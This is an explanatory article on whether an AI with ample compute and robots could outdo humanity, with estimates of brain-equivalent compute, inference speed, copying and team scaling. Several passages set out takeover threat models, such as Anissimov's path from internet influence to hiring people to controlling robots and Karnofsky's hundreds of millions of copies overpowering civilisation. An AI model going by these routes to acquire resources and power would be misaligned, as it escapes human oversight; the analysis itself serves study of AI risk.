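# Why an AI with robots and large computing power could outperform humans in thought and action

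## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

An artificial intelligence (AI) with enough computing power and enough machines under its control could do more intellectual and physical work than humans can. Versions of this claim go back to the 1950s. The early ones concerned only thinking, while later writers included robots and factories as well. The claim concerns what such a system could do, and leaves open whether and when anyone will build one and what goals it would pursue.

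A *digital mind* is an intelligent system that runs as software, so its owners, or the system itself, can copy it, pause it, edit it and move it between computers. It need not be conscious. In the introduction to *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), an essay collection edited with Russell Blackford, Damien Broderick points to chess programs that defeat grandmasters without being self-aware. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do the intellectual work people do, at a competitive cost. An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes many steps toward a goal by itself, using tools such as a web browser. *Compute*, or computing power, is the chips available to run or train AI and the operations they perform. Engineers measure a computer's power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it performs each second. An *actuator* is a part that turns a signal into physical movement, like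 the motor in a robot's elbow, and by extension any machine an AI can operate.

The argument for the claim rests on five premises:

1. Enough compute exists, or soon will, to run a great deal of thinking at the human level.
2. That thinking can be fast, it can go on in many copies at once, and it can be good.
3. The same intelligence can operate machines.
4. Software, compute and machines can each help to make more of themselves.
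5. No input that only people can supply holds the process up.

If all five hold, a digital mind could bring about more thought and more action than humans can muster.

Computing power alone doesn't establish the claim. It might run a million copies of a mediocre worker, or one brilliant worker who takes a year to solve an afternoon's problem, so the argument needs a separate premise about speed, number and quality. Even with that premise, someone could deny that the AI's thinking would affect the physical world, because a system that out-thinks every laboratory on Earth still needs an actuator or a willing person to lift a test tube.

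The claim assumes that AI can multiply itself, which could turn a small lead into a large one. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips and, with the help of robots, builds more chips. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. Robots that build robots would add another loop, increasing the number of machines.

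The last premise is the hardest to establish because it denies that something exists. An automated economy might need thousands of different inputs, and a single one that only people could provide might stall it. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient AI", which would meet the premise in full. Cotra defines it as AI systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots that can keep growing their own population with no mental or physical labour from people. Such systems would keep running and repair what broke even if everyone died of a plague. The conclusion probably doesn't require full self-sufficiency, since an AI that still relied on people for a few inputs could outproduce them if those inputs did not limit how fast it could produce.

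### Three meanings of "outperform"

Outperforming humans can mean beating one expert, a large organisation, or humanity as a whole. Writers on the subject switch between these standards and don't always say so.

A chess program can beat human experts, but only at chess. AGI would have to match experts across nearly all intellectual work, which is far more demanding, though it is still being compared with individual experts.

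Individuals rarely design aircraft or microchips alone, so for most serious work an AI's relevant rival is a firm, a laboratory or a ministry. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) answers a related objection from Bach, who argued that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any one person, and that artificial general intelligence would only give them more of the power they have. Sotala replies that an organisation can do more work in parallel by adding staff, but it cannot raise its serial speed, the rate at which one worker completes steps that must come in order. Nor can it redesign its members' minds. He adds that organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that small interest groups within them can steer them towards their own goals. These are real differences between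 a company and a population of digital minds, but how much they matter depends on whether many copies of an AI would avoid the problems of a large staff.

The highest standard appears in Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who describe systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". This comparison covers more than intelligence. Sotala uses the term *optimization power* for an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which includes its mental faculties, its allies and resources, and its ability to obtain more allies and resources. Humanity starts with nearly all the land, factories, power stations and armies, so even a digital mind that can outthink humanity would have to acquire resources, or the use of them, before it could surpass humanity in optimization power.

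### From ultraintelligent machines to robots

Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, begins the story of rapid machine takeover with Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The mathematician Irving John Good described a mechanism in 1959 and gave it its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities "of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good called this process the "intelligence explosion".

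Good was hopeful about such a machine, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. Most of the paper is about how a brain might represent meaning and memory. Vernor Vinge later quoted the full passage about the intelligence explosion in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In that passage, Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

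Two gaps remain in Good's argument. His machine surpasses any single person, but computers are designed by teams of engineers, so the argument still needs to show that the machine would surpass the team that built it. Good also wrote about design, but a better computer has to be manufactured as well as designed.

*The Age of Robots* (1993), by the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec, starts with the shock AI researchers had in the early 1970s when they attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs for pure reasoning did their jobs about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Moravec argued that this was because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it badly without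 noticing. On this account, human thought would be easier for a machine to match than human movement.

Moravec nonetheless expected computers to close the gap, and sketched four generations of general-purpose robots. The first, in 2000–2010, would run fixed programs with roughly the brain power of a reptile. The second, in 2010–2020, would learn by trial and error. The third, in 2020–2030, would rehearse a task many times in simulation before attempting it, and the fourth, in 2030–2040, would reason as people do. Each generation would do on board the kind of computing that factory supercomputers had done for the previous one. The first generation missed its date, since nobody was selling a general-purpose robot of this kind by 2010.

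The last generation of robots in Moravec's sketch comes close to the whole claim. He imagined giving such a robot only a purpose, such as "earn a living", "make more robots" or "make a smarter robot", and having it work out the detailed program itself. Robot minds would sometimes move into large computers to think hard about something and then return to a body. Companies without human workers would extract their own raw materials and do their own research, including on how to make better robot researchers.

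### Two lists of advantages

Later authors examined why a digital mind might outperform a biological one. Sotala sorted the reasons into four categories. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten reasons, five concerning hardware and five concerning software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. The table compares Bostrom's ten reasons with Sotala's four categories.

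| Category | Sotala (2012) | Bostrom (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Greater serial speed; greater parallel power and memory | Speed of computing elements; internal communication speed; number of computing elements; storage capacity; reliability, lifespan and sensors |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms; new mental modules; modifiable motivation | Editability; new modules, senses and algorithms |
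| Co-operation | Copying; perfect co-operation; better communication; transfer of skills | Duplication; shared goals; shared memory |
| Human handicaps | Biases from limited computation or false assumptions; a habit of modelling other minds as human; socially motivated reasoning | No separate entry |

A *mental module*, in both lists, is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information, as the visual system does in people. A digital mind might have one for computer code. According to Sotala, the hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, and copying depends on having enough hardware to run the copies. Nearly all the other advantages depend on how easily a mind can be understood and changed, which Sotala treats as an open question. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks that no compact theory explains, self-improvement could be slow.

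Neither list includes hands or any other means of physical action. Bostrom mentions extra sensors, but both authors are comparing minds, and an advantage in thought becomes an advantage in action only if the AI has some way to affect the physical world.

### Anissimov's route from the internet to robots

Michael Anissimov proposed such a route in "Threshold Leaps in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a chapter in Blackford and Broderick's collection. He is a futurist and former media director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He considers sophisticated AI potentially the most powerful of all possible agents with more than human intelligence. Such an AI might have millions of processors, each hundreds of millions of times faster than a biological neuron. That ratio is at least ten times the one Bostrom gives for microprocessors and neurons.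 It also compares only components, and a mind made of faster parts need not think faster by the same factor.

In the chapter, an AI begins with influence over the internet, then uses people as tools, and eventually uses robots as tools. Many earlier accounts of explosive AI growth relied instead on molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that would assemble products molecule by molecule and so build new infrastructure very quickly. Anissimov calls this focus unfortunate because such uses of nanotechnology are highly speculative.

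Basing the argument on robots instead of molecular factories makes it easier to check. People can count robots, time their production and observe what they fail to do, but no molecular factory exists to measure. Growth would also be slower with robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought estimates that even after someone perfects a humanoid robot, factories would need years to produce millions, whereas a newly trained AI can run as millions of copies at once.

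An AI could cross the first gap by earning money. According to a review of *Intelligence Unbound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Anissimov "runs the numbers" on AIs that sell their labour online and spend the proceeds on upgrades to their own software and hardware. These AIs would need customers, a means of payment, and work that earns more than their computers cost to run, but they would not need to steal or hack. They could also use the money to hire people. The online supplement to a 2025 book on AI risk, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, says that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer, and describes a language model that drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist.

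An AI without robots could pay people to do physical work for it. It could direct their labour better than any existing employer, and might well outperform a large organisation, but it could not get more physical work done than humanity can supply. To exceed that total it would need machines, so the strongest form of the claim depends on robots.

For that stage, Anissimov suggests that robots connected to the internet could draw on the full cognitive resources of the core AI, as far as bandwidth and computing budgets permit. A robot would not have to carry its whole brain, as Moravec's mostly did. Even an inexpensive robot could be controlled by a powerful AI, which could shift its computing power to whichever robot needed it. But the system would depend on its network connection and need enough computing power to think for thousands of robots at once.

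Blackford's introduction reports that Anissimov expects the change to be "sharp, sudden, and rapid", with an extraordinary variety of designs once powerful AIs take part in AI research. The reviewer found the scenario of AIs selling their labour detailed and plausible, but asked how far anyone can trust such forecasts. The next chapter in the collection supports that doubt. In it, Stuart Armstrong and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined past predictions about AI and found that few had succeeded, and that experts and non-experts differed little. Anissimov's chapter is best read as describing a possible path, and the speed it predicts is the least certain part.

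### The claim without superintelligence

Good, Bostrom and Anissimov imagined an AI much cleverer than a person. Holden Karnofsky dropped that assumption in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky supposes an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies, by Karnofsky's estimate. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to use it more efficiently. Karnofsky compares them to a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, as numerous as people on Earth and growing fast, who can reach Earth only through the internet.

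This version depends less on the quality of the AIs than on how many there are. Karnofsky asks whether such a population could overpower civilisation if it tried, and leaves why it would try to other essays.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, runs in millions of instances and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones for its own use. Amodei calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but adds that it may be slowed by the response time of the physical world or of the software it works with.

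## How much thinking could today's computers run, and how fast?

Testing the argument's first premise, about the supply of compute, requires knowing how much compute a human-level mind needs. Researchers have estimated this from the brain, the only known system that can do everything people do, and from trained AI models, which can do only part of it but whose computing needs engineers can measure.

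### Estimates from the brain

Later calculations often start from a figure in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task the brain can, given the right software.

He gave most weight to the *mechanistic method*, which counts the signals that pass between nerve cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons (a hundred billion), and they connect at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions called synapses. On the estimates Carlsmith finds most plausible, each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of what one signal does to the neuron receiving it takes about one arithmetic operation.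 Carlsmith allowed up to 100, in case the real process is more complicated:

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second × 1 to 100 operations per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A neuron also has to combine its incoming signals and either fire or stay quiet. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which adds up to the same range across the whole brain. He thinks the brain's learning processes plausibly fit within that range too. He doubts that the brain's other ways of signalling, some of them chemical, need comparable compute, because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precise than ordinary firing.

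The *functional method* estimates the brain's computing power by measuring the compute a machine needs for a task the brain also does, then scaling up to the whole brain. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ operations per picture. People recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that this task uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity and that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times more compute, which puts the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls these assumptions "very made-up", and scaling up from the retina instead gives a range of 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

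Physics gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the brain's roughly 20 watts could perform about 7×10²¹ ordinary operations a second. The limit isn't strict, because the brain may not compute the way chips do, but several of the experts were confident that the real requirement is far lower. Carlsmith also looked briefly at how much information the brain moves around compared with computers. One such comparison suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less and another suggests 10¹⁶ or more, but he vetted neither.

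Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gave a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better design might use fewer. The requirement could also be higher, since one very detailed model of a single neuron, multiplied across the brain, would suggest about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

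### From one server to all the world's chips

A current server with eight AI chips performs about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, a coarse number format that companies now commonly use to run models. The server can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an employee works about 2,000, or 23 per cent of them. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, replacing one employee therefore takes an average of 0.23×10¹⁵ FLOP/s over the year, so one server could match about 130 employees.

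The research group Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in units of the H100, the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Under the method in its *AI Chip Sales*, a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the rated speed of an H100 as 1.979×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about two brains at Carlsmith's central figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. Together those 16 million could perform about 3.2×10²² FLOP/s.

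| Compute assumed per brain | Full-time workers matched by one server | Full-time workers matched by all AI chips running at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 13,000 | 14 billion |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 130 | 140 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1.3 | 1.4 million |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 0.00013 | 140 |

If Carlsmith's low figure for the computing power needed to match a human brain is right, the chips already installed could do more thinking than the whole human population. If the figure is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, they could do about as much as the staff of one very large company, and if it is 10²¹, about as much as a village. The central row of the table comfortably supports the premise, but its exact number is too uncertain to rely on.

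No single AI has all of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for about 35 million workers in the table's central row. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total 8-bit compute rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the figures for the end of 2026 would be about two and a half times those in the table.

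A more serious problem is that the table uses the speeds on the chips' specification sheets. Carlsmith's estimates assume that a computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, which is often untrue of real computers. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation of a brain, storing the strength of every synapse would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he didn't have, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Language models have a milder version of this problem. In its work on OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that chips running models achieve between 5 and 30 per cent of their rated speed. At those rates, the 140 million workers in the central row would fall to between 7 and 42 million.

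In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index, described by the Russian technology outlet iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once if each came from an AI agent with 262,000 tokens of earlier material in memory. A *token* is the piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes in one step. By this measure, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, much faster than raw compute, because Nvidia's newest chips have more and faster memory. One GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, has eight times the capacity of the older H200. But the index is a calculation, and when Epoch AI checked it with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of the predicted throughput.

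### Estimates from trained models

Karnofsky's count of several hundred million copies rests on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. The gap is wide because developers train a model by running it an enormous number of times and adjusting it as they go. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The number of copies follows from a division:

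number of copies × running time of each = compute used in training ÷ compute per second for one copy

In the essay on Cold Takes, each copy of the AI runs for about a year. The copies number more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, or 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The estimate describes a future system, which Karnofsky supposes someone will build around 2036. A copy that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 3×10²² operations in a year, so 300 million copies would perform about 10³¹. All the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would take ten years at their full rated speed to do that year's work, or one year if a copy needs only a tenth as much compute. The estimate is not a fully independent check on the brain-based figures, because Karnofsky took the compute requirements from a report by Ajeya Cotra that draws on Carlsmith's work.

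The same reasoning gives smaller numbers for models closer to the present. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, each producing ten words a second. It also quotes Amodei's figure of "millions of instances", which assumes that the computers used to train a model are reused to run it, at the size he projected for about 2027.

Counting tokens gives an estimate of AI labor that doesn't depend on a theory of the brain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 could produce in a day, then divided by the number a human worker processes. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ operations a day at realistic efficiency. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.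 An estimate based on ChatGPT's message counts gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion.

The human side of the division is harder to estimate. Epoch AI uses a figure of around 380 words a minute for human thought, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, if a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, Epoch AI also compared tokens used per task. On software tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, the same output equals only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two comparisons, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to 300 million.

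These workers can only do tasks that GPT-5 can do, but there are far more of them than an estimate based on the brain would give. Dividing the same 10²⁵ daily operations among brains that run at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for eight hours gives about 350,000 workers, a twentieth as many. The counts differ because GPT-5 needs less computation. Human thinking at 380 words a minute is about eight tokens a second, and GPT-5 can produce eight tokens with between one and five trillion operations, which is less than even the bottom of Carlsmith's range. A language model doesn't have to see, balance or move a body, and it cannot do all the mental work a person can. For the work it can do, though, the central brain figure looks far too high.

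More recent estimates cover the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, then the most capable downloadable model. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second with short requests, but only 500 million with the long requests typical of agents, which require keeping far more text in memory. Even the lower rate is equivalent to 60 million people thinking at once, if a model's token is again counted as equal to a person's. But much of this capacity is already in use. The same analysis estimates that worldwide demand is between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and is growing about tenfold a year.

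In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) projected 2025 through 2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, and calculated how many agents the resulting chips could run. Agents running day and night on today's most capable models would supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the figure is 8 billion. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. These figures count all working hours, including those in which an agent makes no progress. Data centres may also take longer to build than the chips take to ship.

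Estimates of this kind go out of date quickly because the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The same money therefore buys many more copies of an equally good model each year. On the evidence so far, today's chips could do as much thinking as millions of workers, and probably tens of millions, though only the kinds of thinking that current models can do. This estimate doesn't account for how well so many copies would work together.

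### Clock speed and speed of thought

Throughput is the amount of work that all running copies of a digital mind complete in a given time. It can be very high even if each copy is slow, just as a large typing pool can produce many pages without any fast typists. For a problem whose steps must be done in order, the speed of a single copy, or serial speed, matters more.

Computer hardware seems to have an enormous speed advantage over the brain. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, or 2.5 million times faster. Bostrom concludes that the brain can carry out little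 more than a hundred sequential steps in under a second, so it has to rely on doing many things in parallel. He also concludes that slow fibres limit the brain's size. If any two parts are to exchange signals within a hundredth of a second, a brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across, whereas an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the speeds of transistors and neurons to argue that a digital mind could think much faster than a person. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons, by their figure, fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. Even if reproducing the effect of one firing took a thousand switches in sequence, a digital mind would still think 10,000 times faster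 than a person.

They offer this calculation as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a prediction of how many operations it takes to simulate a neuron. It assumes circuits built specially for human-style thought, with as much as possible wired in permanently. It also leaves out the work of determining whether a neuron fires, although they would be surprised if that needed well over a thousand switches in a row. Nobody has built such a device, and present AI models run on very different chips.

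On those chips, a model takes a great many clock cycles to produce one token. It writes tokens in order, because each depends on the ones before. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, from memory and do arithmetic with them, layer by layer. Epoch AI works through the case of Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second. Reading the weights once therefore takes about 0.87 milliseconds, which limits a single stream of text to about 1,150 tokens a second. (Engineers can get round the limit to some extent by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large one check them all in one pass.)

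A 2 GHz clock ticks about 1.7 million times in the 0.87 milliseconds the computer takes per token. A person thinking at 380 words a minute takes about 120 milliseconds for a token's worth of thought, and a neuron can fire at most 24 times in that period. The brain needs very few steps per token because it does a vast amount in each. The computer's ten-million-fold lead in clock speed therefore shrinks to about 140-fold in tokens per second, even under ideal conditions. Matching the claim of 10,000 times human speed would take about 83,000 tokens a second in a single stream.

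Measured performance is lower. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of a closely related model, Kimi K2.5. The chips achieved about 30 per cent of their rated memory speed, and each step took an extra five milliseconds for communication and other overheads. With these corrections, a token takes about eight milliseconds, so one copy produces about 125 tokens a second, or 15 times the pace of human thought. Guessing ahead might roughly triple that. These speeds are within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed, but nearer the lower end.

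A model can write tokens quickly and still take a long time to finish a task. If GPT-5 needs between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do an hour of a programmer's work, a copy producing 125 tokens a second would take between 13 minutes and a little over two hours. At the upper end, it would be slower than the programmer, even though it thinks 15 times as fast when measured in tokens. A better model could finish sooner at the same token speed by trying fewer approaches that fail.

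### Fast copies or many copies

The owner of a rack can make each copy run faster, but the rack then produces less text in total. Fetching the weights takes the same time whether the chips use them for one stream of text or for hundreds, so operators serve many users together in a *batch*. Each additional user adds some work, because the chips must also read that user's stored text and do the arithmetic for it.

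Epoch AI's calculation for the rack assumes that each user sends 8,000 tokens of text and gets 1,000 back. For a batch of *B* users, the time in milliseconds is the larger of 869 + 0.5*B*, for moving data from memory, and 1.5*B*, for the arithmetic. The table applies this formula to four batch sizes, before any allowance for inefficiency.

| Users served at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the whole rack |
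|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 330 | 667,000 |

Increasing the number of users on a rack from one to 870 cuts each user's speed by a third but multiplies the rack's total output by 580. Beyond that point the arithmetic units are fully busy, so adding users only slows everyone down. An AI with a whole rack to itself would run 50% faster than a copy in the full batch, but each token would cost 580 times as much. The best batch size is smaller for longer texts, because each user's stored material takes more work to process. At 25,000 tokens, it falls from about 870 users to 130.

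An operator can also run a language model faster by spreading it across more chips, so that each chip has fewer weights to read. The chips then have to exchange results at every layer, and past some point the extra communication takes more time than the split saves. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It accounts for arithmetic, memory, and the capacity and delays of the network between chips, and searches for the arrangement that gives the highest serial speed at each cost per token. The result for any given language model is a curve on which faster text costs more per token.

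Until recently, few customers had reason to pay for faster output. Developers once thought ten tokens a second was good enough because people read at about that speed, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*. Now models reason at length before they answer, and agents take long chains of steps that no person reads, so generating text faster delivers results sooner. Groq and Cerebras make chips specially for this market. These are often 5 to 10 times faster than an H100 running the same model, but they cost more, according to mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference*.

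A digital mind with a fixed amount of compute would face the same choice between speed and number of copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, mostly on specialised chips. Those copies would do as much thinking in a day as 50 million at human speed. The same hardware could probably run more than 50 million slow copies, because running copies faster reduces the total amount of thinking it can do. Fast copies would still be better for a long proof or a difficult design, where each step depends on the last, while slow ones would be better for reading ten million documents.

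### Waiting

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a job spent thinking, and AI agents already lose time waiting for the programs they use. In AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that measures how many coding agents a computer can serve at once, each call to a simulated tool takes a median of one second, according to NVIDIA. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens and then waits one second for a test to run. At 125 tokens a second, the cycle takes nine seconds. A model ten times as fast would cut it to 1.8 seconds, a fivefold gain. A model a hundred times as fast would cut it to about 1.1 seconds, and no model could cut it below one second because the test would still take that long.

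The same rule applies to whole projects. If waiting takes up a share *w* of a project and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

If a project spends a fifth of its time waiting and the rest thinking, making the thinking 50 times faster makes the whole project 4.6 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would make it only five times faster.

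Experience inside AI companies fits this pattern, though waiting is surely only part of the explanation. *My picture of the present in AI*, a commentator's 2026 assessment, estimates that AI tools had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. The models write far faster than any engineer, but people still had to check the output and do what the models could not, and experiments still took time to run.

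Outside a computer, the waits are longer. Cells divide at their own pace, a ship carrying equipment takes weeks to cross an ocean, and an official may take weeks to process an application. A mind running at 50 times human speed could do 50 weeks of human thinking while it waited a week for a cell culture. It could use that time to plan, work on other projects or simulate the result, and with enough laboratory equipment it could run many experiments at once. But when the design of one experiment depends on the result of another, it has to wait for that result.

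## Do many copies add up to better work?

If one copy of a digital mind can do useful work, its owner can run as many more as the hardware allows. Whether a thousand copies get a thousand times as much done depends on the task and on how well the copies work together.

### What copying provides

A person needs two or three decades of care and education before doing most kinds of skilled work. Sotala cites an estimate that the first 18 years cost American parents $216,000 to $252,000. Copying a digital mind takes only as long as copying its files, and the copy starts with everything the original knew. Sotala also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who expects owners to keep adding copies until each one earns no more than its hardware costs.

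In theory, copying would also help with skills, memory and goals. One mind could learn a skill and hand it to the others as a file. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom imagines a billion copies periodically merging their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. This requires a standard format for memories, which he thinks the first digital copies of human brains would lack. He also describes a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs that share a goal and so would avoid the conflicts of interest that slow down human groups.

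Current AI agents have the first of these advantages in full. An operator can start a thousand instances of a model, each as able as the first. Skills spread more slowly, because what one copy works out during a job does not automatically reach the others. A developer can train a skill into a model, so that every new copy has it, or write instructions in a text file for any copy to read. In the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), each agent had its own conversation with the model and could not see its teammates' reasoning or history. The agents shared information only through messages and files, so their common memory was more like an office's shared drive than Bostrom's merged databases.

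The idea that copies of a model would work together like a clan is still conjecture. Copies have the same trained habits, but each pursues the goal in its own instructions, so two copies with different instructions can get in each other's way.

### Amdahl's law

Even perfect colleagues cannot divide every task. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the speed-up when *n* workers share a task and only a fraction *p* of it can be split:

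speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*)

Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, of which 95 can be split among copies and five have to be done in order. A thousand copies would finish the 95 hours of work in about six minutes, but the rest would still take five hours. The whole job would go about 20 times faster, and a million copies would hardly improve on that.

| Share of the task that can be split | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
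|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

The formula has the same form as the one for waiting, with indivisible steps in place of delays.

Sotala also mentions John Gustafson, who replied to Amdahl in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. The divisible part of the work then grows while the indivisible part stays about the same. For example, a team might spend five hours choosing a method and 95 hours reading documents. With 1,000 copies, it could read 1,000 times as many documents in the same 100 hours. Large numbers of copies are therefore better suited to enormous searches than to finishing an ordinary job quickly.

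### When teams beat a single agent

Amdahl's law leaves out the time and effort workers need to communicate. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with teams, whose members have to use some of their compute to communicate. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving every arrangement the same tools, prompts and total compute. On financial analysis, which breaks up easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

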